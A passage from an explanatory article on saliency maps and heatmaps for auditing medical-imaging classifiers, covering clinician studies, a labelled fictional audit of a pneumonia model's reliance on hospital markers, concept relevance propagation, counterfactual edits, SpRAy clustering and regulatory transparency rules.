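One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas clearly outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the maps were obviously faulty and expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. But the biased predictions mainly lowered specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have, and the maps did little to prevent this.

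With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher among participants who saw maps than among those who didn't (95% interval: 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher), so the maps may have given some protection. But they didn't give enough, because accuracy with the biased model and its maps was still 9.1 points lower than without AI (95% interval: 4.9 to 13.2 points lower).

Some participants may not have known what the heatmaps meant. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them. The participants also took the survey online and weren't specialists in reading images. Radiologists, or clinicians who had learned to recognize a faulty map, might respond differently.

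### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

In experiments, people outside medicine also tend to accept wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants. Grad-CAM and BagNet produced heatmaps, while the other two matched parts of the image to parts of training images.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

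The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about which prediction is right, but people need to compare several explanations to use it. A reviewer normally sees only the map for the model's top answer. These overall figures combine heatmaps with the other explanations, so the result for heatmaps alone could be better or worse.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured separately how students respond to right and wrong AI predictions when solving visual puzzles. For each puzzle, the students chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either an occlusion heatmap or a written explanation from a language model. The explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0%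 to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

The second experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others saw AI predictions that were right for six of ten puzzles. The researchers measured agreement, how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and recovery, how often they rejected a wrong answer and found the correct one. Overall accuracy combines the two:

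accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery

| What participants saw with the prediction | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

The paper shows the heatmap group's agreement and recovery only in a chart, but its text narrows the possible values. Recovery was between the two values in the table and accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5%, so by the formula, agreement was between about 64% and 90%. In every group that saw predictions, people were much more likely to follow a right prediction than to correct a wrong one. None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant, although the difference in recovery came close (p = 0.055).

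Low recovery reflects both too much trust in the AI and the difficulty of the puzzles. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of them, so someone who correctly distrusted the AI would often have picked another wrong answer. In a yes-or-no decision about pneumonia, rejecting a wrong prediction leaves only the right answer.

The comparison between groups is also imperfect because the researchers chose each group's puzzles to get six right predictions and four wrong ones. Better heatmaps might have helped more, since these had some of the drawing faults described earlier. The software scaled each map separately, dropped the sign and laid Jet colours over the puzzle at half strength.

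### Radiologists who distrusted an accurate model

Odd maps can also make people distrust a model that is usually right. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise a group of muscle diseases on MRI scans. It classified 94.8% of images correctly in cross-validation. Seven radiologists then commented on five of its maps.

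Most of the comments were critical. One radiologist complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and another had expected the red area to be more symmetrical. Others called the maps generic, incomplete or of little use for diagnosis. A few found individual maps meaningful, and some said a map helped when it marked the healthier part of a muscle, because this made the diseased part easier to recognise. None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and two said they tended to distrust it.

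The radiologists may have judged the maps correctly and still been wrong about the model. Blurring the highest-scoring parts of the muscle scans changed the model's output, on average, almost exactly as much as blurring the lowest-scoring parts. The maps therefore gave little idea of what the model used, and a reviewer couldn't tell from them whether its high accuracy came from relevant features. Seven people's opinions of five maps are also weak evidence about how radiologists would act on a prediction.

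The radiologists disagreed about where the heat should be, so the same map could look right to one reviewer and completely wrong to another. On the fifth scan, about 80% of the heat fell inside the region a senior radiologist had marked, but only 2% fell inside one participant's region and none inside another's.

### Studies in which maps improved accuracy

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then read them again with the maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors per 912 images to about one), and they took about 25% less time.

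In this study, the map's highest point fell on the tumour 91% of the time, far more often than in the X-ray study. A radiologist could therefore use the map to find a small tumour and then check it on the scan, and there were few misplaced maps to mislead anyone. But all the radiologists read the images without maps first, so a second look at the same images may explain some of the improvement in accuracy and speed. The design also can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of any hint it gave about the model's answer.

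The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect of a saliency map separately from the effect of the AI's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last readings would have shown a 6-point gain for AI with maps, without showing that 5.2 points of it came from the prediction.

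The best sign that highlighting might warn people about errors comes from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), in which clinicians identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Both differences are in the desired direction, but the standard errors were large. Accuracy followed similar trends with and without explanations, and wrong predictions either misled the clinicians or had no significant effect.

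These results suggest that a map is most likely to help when it highlights something small that the reviewer can check in the image. There is much less evidence that reviewers can use the location of the highlighted area to tell whether a prediction is wrong.

### When to show a map beside a decision

A hospital could reasonably use a map to show reviewers where to look, provided the map has passed tests on the model in use and usually marks the finding on that hospital's X-rays. Reviewers should still have to find the disease on the X-ray itself. If the map is meant to warn of errors, the hospital should first show, on its own cases, that reviewers who see the map reject more wrong predictions without rejecting too many right ones.

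The reviewer should record a first opinion before seeing the prediction or the map, so that it's possible to tell later whether the AI changed the decision. When the map appears, the plain X-ray should stay visible next to it, along with the model's confidence and the local error rate at that confidence, such as "43 of the last 100 flags like this were wrong". The display should also include a short note that a well-placed map doesn't confirm the prediction. If the map highlights the marker, the reviewer should report it to whoever audits the model and decide about the patient from the X-ray and other clinical information.

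To measure over-reliance, the hospital needs cases with known answers, including enough that the classifier gets wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) treats a diagnosis that matches a visible wrong AI suggestion as a sign of over-reliance. But some physicians would have given that diagnosis anyway, so the hospital also needs to measure how much more often reviewers make these mistakes with AI than without it.

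Suppose three randomly assigned groups of reviewers get the following results:

| Reviewers | Correct when the classifier is right | Correct when the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75% | 80% |
| With prediction | 88% | 55% |
| With prediction and map | 90% | 50% |

When reviewers work alone, they make the same mistake as the classifier in 20% of the cases it gets wrong. This rises to 45% when they see the classifier's prediction, and to 50% when they also see the map. The prediction therefore causes 25 percentage points of over-reliance, and the map adds another 5.

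Whether the map improves overall accuracy depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers are 84.7% accurate when they see only the prediction and 86.0% accurate when they also see the map. If it is wrong in half of the cases, they are 71.5% accurate with the prediction and 70.0% accurate with both, and they would do better with neither, at 77.5%. In this example, adding the map lowers accuracy once the classifier is wrong in more than about 29% of cases. A single accuracy figure from a study with an unusually good or bad classifier can therefore be misleading, so researchers should report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

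Another check is to give some reviewers faulty maps. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a small test of this kind on tables of patient data, in which the researchers shuffled the explanations for ten cases without telling the doctors. For X-rays, the faulty map could be one from another patient. If reviewers accept predictions as often with the faulty map as with the correct one, they are probably responding to the presence of a map and not to what it highlights.

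Test conditions should match normal work as closely as possible. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and were less accurate than the researchers had expected. People who can't see an X-ray properly may rely on the AI more than they would at a hospital workstation.

Asking reviewers whether they want maps won't show whether maps help them review decisions. Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues preferred a model with explanations and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

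## Carrying out and recording an audit that uses maps

Suppose a hospital group is thinking of buying the pneumonia classifier and hires an auditor to find out whether the classifier relies on hospital markers. The developer trained the classifier on X-rays from Hospital A, where pneumonia was common, and Hospital B, where it was rare. Each hospital has its own style of marker. The hospitals and the audit results are fictional, but researchers have tried each kind of test on real models.

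### Stating what would refute the suspicion

The auditor suspects that Hospital A's marker raises the pneumonia logit. To test this, the auditor will use software to remove the marker, measure how much the logit drops, and subtract the drop caused by making the same edit at a matched place. Before computing any maps, the auditor decides that a difference of 0.3 logits would be large enough to matter, because it could raise a probability from 50% to 57%. A 95% interval for the difference that lies entirely above 0.3 would support the suspicion, and one entirely below 0.3 would refute it for practical purposes. An interval that includes 0.3 would be inconclusive.

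Without this threshold, the verdict could depend on the sample size. A trivial difference of 0.02 might be statistically significant with 10,000 X-rays, while a large difference might not be with only 10.

The auditor picks 400 X-rays with Hospital A's marker, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Each comes from a different patient, because several X-rays of one person aren't independent evidence. Kuturin and colleagues tested maps of their detector of AI-generated photographs on 368 edited photographs, which showed only 217 different scenes. Counting each scene rather than each photograph as one observation widened their intervals by 5% to 64%.

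The auditor also checks the image that the classifier receives after software has prepared the X-ray. Kuturin and colleagues' detector received only the central square of each photograph, and a similar crop could cut off a marker near the edge of an X-ray. The classifier couldn't use the marker on those X-rays, but it might on X-rays of a different shape, where the crop could leave the marker in.

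### Comparing two maps with controls

Both maps will explain the pneumonia logit. Kuturin and colleagues also required every method they tested to explain the same output. If a method couldn't run, they recorded it as invalid instead of letting it explain a different output.

The auditor computes an occlusion map, using blur to hide each region, and an integrated-gradients map, averaged over a black and a white baseline. The two methods work differently, so they are less likely to share a fault than two kinds of gradient map. The marker lies in one square of a 7 by 7 grid, and that square covers about 2% of the image. The table shows the square's average share of the positive scores.

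| Map | Share of positive scores at the marker (fictional) |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 11% |
| Integrated gradients | 6% |
| Edge drawing (control) | 6% |
| Random noise (control) | 2% |
| Centred blob (control) | 0% |

The integrated-gradients map is no brighter at the marker than a drawing of the image's edges, so it doesn't support the suspicion. The occlusion map does support it, and both maps did better than the controls in a deletion test. These results are a good reason to edit the marker, but not yet enough to report a finding about the classifier.

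The auditor should also decide, before seeing the results, how to handle images without a usable map or a positive prediction. Kuturin and colleagues' detector flagged 75 of 200 edited photographs. When they scored every missed photograph as zero, as they had planned, the pixel precision of their own map fell from 0.466 to 0.200. An audit can report both figures, because only the second reflects the detector's misses as well as the map's precision.

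### Removing, isolating and swapping the marker

The software removes the marker by filling its place from the surrounding pixels. This lowers the logit by 0.84 on average, compared with 0.06 for the same edit at a matched place. The difference is 0.78 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.86). It is 0.71 (0.63 to 0.79) when the software fills with blur instead. Both intervals are entirely above 0.3.

The edit also changes decisions. Among the 200 patients without pneumonia, the classifier flags 46 X-rays when the marker is present and 22 when it is absent. Twenty-five flags disappear and one appears, so the false-alarm rate falls by 12 percentage points (7 to 17).

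The auditor saves the original X-rays again with the same software and settings as the edited ones, in case the classifier reacts to the file's compression. The way a file is saved can have a large effect. In one of Kuturin and colleagues' tests, a third of the images crossed their detector's threshold when saved in at least one of eight ways.

Next, the auditor keeps the marker and blurs everything else. The average logit is −1.2, compared with −2.1 when the marker is blurred too. These correspond to probabilities of 23% and 11%. The marker therefore raises the logit on its own, but not enough for a flag, which requires a probability of 50%.

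Finally, the auditor takes 400 X-rays from Hospital B and replaces their markers with Hospital A's. The logit rises by 0.69 (0.61 to 0.77). Pasting in a marker from another Hospital B X-ray changes it by only 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07), so the rise comes from the marker's style, not from the pasting.

Any of these steps could have failed, and each failure would block a particular conclusion:

| Step | What failure looks like | Conclusion it blocks |
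|---|---|---|
| State the claim | The auditor chooses the threshold after seeing the results | The effect is large enough to matter |
| Choose the output and baseline | The marker has the same brightness as the baseline | A marker with a score of zero has no effect |
| Compute two maps | The maps disagree about the marker | Either map is enough to identify the cue |
| Compare with controls | An edge drawing is as bright at the marker | The brightness reflects what the classifier learned |
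| Remove the marker | The matched edit has as large an effect, or the two fillings give opposite results | The marker itself raises the logit |
| Keep only the marker | The fully blurred image has the same logit | The marker has an effect on its own |
| Swap the markers | A new marker in the old style changes the logit as much | The classifier distinguishes the two styles |
| Test reviewers | They blame the marker just as often in sound classifiers | Maps help people recognise the fault |

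### Testing the reviewers and reporting the result

The edits have shown that the classifier uses the marker. The hospital group may want to know whether its staff could use maps to find a fault like this in the next classifier. To test this, the auditor trains two more classifiers, one on X-rays where a marker is correlated with pneumonia and one on X-rays where it isn't, and uses the same edits to confirm that only the first relies on the marker.

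Sixty reviewers see maps and 60 don't. Each reviewer judges both classifiers in random order, without knowing how many are faulty or which cues to suspect.

| Reviewers who blamed the marker (fictional) | With maps | Without maps | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 25 (8 to 42) |
| Sound classifier | 21 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 15 (−1 to 31) |

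The maps helped reviewers find the fault, but they may also have caused false alarms. There was only one classifier of each kind, so the result might not hold for other classifiers.

The auditor can report that Hospital A's marker raises the pneumonia logit by about 0.8 and causes about 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy patients, with the intervals given above. The auditor should also state that the marker alone doesn't trigger a flag in these tests and list what the audit didn't cover, such as exposure, image compression and X-rays from other hospitals.

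### Finding out which feature the model used

The audit so far doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the letter on the marker, the metal or something else. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a method that can help. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

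relevance passed to input i = relevance of the unit × (contribution of i / sum of all contributions)

If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. At the end, every pixel has a score.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) does the same, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance that passes through one or a few channels and sets the rest to zero. This produces a separate map for each channel. For the marker, one map might show 1.6 points passing through a channel that responds to letters, and another might show 0.4 points passing through one that responds to metal.

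To find out what a channel responds to, the software collects the images in which the channel was most relevant to an output, which can differ from the images that activate it most. In one example, an ordinary map of a photograph of a safe highlighted a band with a watermark. The images that most activated the channels involved suggested that these channels detected white strokes, but the images in which they were most relevant suggested that they detected written characters.

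Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 most relevant channels one by one. The watermark helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't necessary. They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels mattered and found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops and screws. An auditor could search in the same way for other diagnoses that depend on a hospital marker.

They also tested the method with people, in the experiment mentioned earlier in which Grad-CAM did better than integrated gradients. One of two classifiers had learned to use a black border around the image, and participants judged from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP and example images, they were right 89.1% of the time when the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% when it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, they were right 74.9% and 52.6% of the time. CRP helped considerably,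 but people still blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect. They also knew about the border beforehand, which makes the task easier than searching for an unknown cue. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods.

One CRP map takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, and a picture of the main concepts in an image takes seconds. Naming the concepts takes longer, because a person has to look at the examples and work out what they have in common. A channel may also respond to more than one concept. One of the watermark channels also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so removing it could have made the network worse at recognizing both.

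### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit, such as removing the marker, changes one property of an image and leaves the rest as it was. Image generators can also change properties that a map can't isolate because they have no single location.

In one kind of counterfactual, software looks for a small, realistic change to an image that reverses the classifier's decision. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show this with a classifier of smiling faces that relied on a watermark. To turn a "not smiling" prediction into "smiling", the software made the watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged, so a reviewer can see the shortcut at once. But if the software doesn't keep the image realistic, it may reverse the decision with changes that look like noise and reveal no recognisable feature.

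In another kind of audit, the auditor chooses a property and measures how the classifier responds when it changes. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, changed the direction from which an X-ray seemed to have been taken. Front-to-back images are more common for patients too ill to stand, so a classifier might use the view as a sign of disease. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each with a stronger artificial link between view and fluid than the last. The share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% with no added link to 47% with the strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an auditor who checked only AUC would have missed the shortcut.

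The 11% shows why the auditor needs a reference model. An auditor with one classifier, whose predictions changed in 15% of cases, couldn't tell how many of the changes came from the classifier's reliance on the view and how many from imperfect edits. In a separate evaluation by Xing and colleagues, another classifier recognised the original presence or absence of fluid in only 72.6% of X-rays after a change of view. That classifier may have made some of the errors itself, but the generator may also have added or removed fluid.

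The method also assumes that the researchers have included every common cause of the properties they edit. If very ill patients tend to have front-to-back X-rays and the generator has no separate setting for how ill a patient is, changing an image to that view could also add signs of illness.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects in *RoentMod*. Their software adds a disease to a real X-ray according to a written instruction. A radiologist and a trainee each checked 400 edited X-rays, and they judged 93% of the 800 realistic. For six of eight diseases, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. But an unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most other diseases, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so the realism figure may be too high.

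Cooke and colleagues found that adding one disease to images raised four existing models' predictions for other diseases, which they interpreted as likely shortcut learning. But some of the increase could be correct, because the edit may also have added a second finding. An auditor should therefore have someone check the edited images for unrequested changes before attributing the increase to a fault in the classifier.

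Realism isn't enough for an audit, because a realistic edited image can still contain changes unrelated to the classifier's reasons. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell edited retinal images from real ones, but this limit still applies. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes the problem and avoids a separate generator by building the edits from the classifier's own sufficient regions.

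One check that takes little work is to put an X-ray through the generator without requesting any change. Xing and colleagues found that, even without a requested change, a generator trained on one collection distorted the area around the lungs in images from another. Adapting the part that encodes and redraws the image largely removed the distortion. If the logit moves by 0.5 when the property is left unchanged, the auditor can't attribute an effect of that size to a requested edit.

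Once trained, such a generator is fast. Cooke and colleagues' software takes less than 2 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Training a generator or adapting one to a new hospital takes more work, and the auditor still has to choose which property to edit.

### Grouping maps from many images

Sometimes the auditor has no particular cue in mind and thousands of maps to look through. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced, sorts them into groups. The software shrinks the maps to a common size and calculates how similar they are, for example with:

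similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between two maps, calculated from the differences between their scores, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. Identical maps get a similarity of 1, and maps 2σ apart get 0.14. The software then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links to other groups. A person examines images from each group and decides what they have in common. If 3% of the pneumonia maps form a separate group with bright corners, the auditor has a cue to test and an estimate of how common it is.

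The analyst has to choose how many groups to look for, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) bases this choice on gaps between the eigenvalues, numbers that the grouping method calculates from the similarities. The 2025 paper then averages the maps in each group, which makes the groups easier to compare but can hide a rare cue.

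Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds known shortcuts. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, including one or two rare groups of ten images in which the cue didn't match the usual label. When the cue was background brightness, SpRAy sorted nearly all the images correctly. This result is useful because brightness affects the whole image. Delzer and Bender used scores from layers inside the network, where cues that overlap in the picture can be easier to separate.

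SpRAy did much worse with less obvious cues. For the smiling faces, it put 30 images into one rare group, including only six of the ten that belonged there. The researchers couldn't get usable groups at all for a hair-colour classifier that used gender as a cue. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They already knew which cue they were looking for and doubted that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

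Sometimes SpRAy found a different pattern, such as a black bar across some tissue images. Delzer and Bender counted this as a failure because they were looking for colour differences between hospitals. An auditor could consider it a discovery, but would have to edit the bar to find out whether the classifier used it.

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, search for suspicious images by comparing two maps of each image. One is a Grad-CAM map of the classifier. The other comes from a second model that learns which images the classifier gets wrong, and is meant to mark the object's proper features. The software flags an image if the maps differ enough, and once a person confirms a shortcut, it retrieves similar images. It flagged about 35% to 40% of the test images. Many were repeats of the same few patterns, but the researchers didn't have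 people check how many were real shortcuts. They also warn that if a shortcut appears in nearly all the data, the second model may treat it as a proper feature, and the hospital marker could be such a case.

### What the audit record must contain

Another person should be able to repeat the audit and get the same numbers. The record therefore needs:

- the claim, the threshold and the planned analysis, with the date on which the auditor fixed them;
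- the exact version of the model, its threshold for a flag, and every step that prepares an X-ray, including resizing and cropping;
- identifiers for the X-rays and patients, and the rule for choosing them;
- the output explained, the map methods, baselines, fillings, software versions and random seeds;
- the raw signed scores of every map and control, and the settings used to draw them;
- the number of blank or failed maps, and how the analysis treated them;
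- the outlines of the marker and the matched places, the edited images, and the logit before and after each edit;
- for CRP, counterfactuals or SpRAy, the chosen layers, generator or grouping settings, including those that didn't work;
- what each reviewer saw, the instructions and time they had, and their answers;
- any changes to the plan, and who paid for the audit.

Kuturin and colleagues keep their study's raw results outside their public code repository, so readers can check the procedure there but not the numbers. They also downloaded five public detectors for comparison without specifying versions, so someone who repeats the test may get different models.

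The record needs to include the raw scores because preparing a map for display can change the result. When Kuturin and colleagues removed the lower scores from their map for display, the share of the positive scores inside the edited region rose from 0.278 to 0.476, while pixel precision fell from 0.486 to 0.434. If privacy rules prevent the auditor from sharing the X-rays, others may still be able to check the calculations using the logits and raw scores.

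Developers can make a model's maps misleading without changing its predictions, so auditors should compute the maps themselves.

### What the law and medical-device guidance ask for

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, doesn't specifically require saliency maps. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it covers a separate list of uses and wouldn't normally apply to a diagnostic X-ray classifier. In June 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles on the transparency of medical devices that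 use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The principles don't prescribe a particular kind of explanation either.
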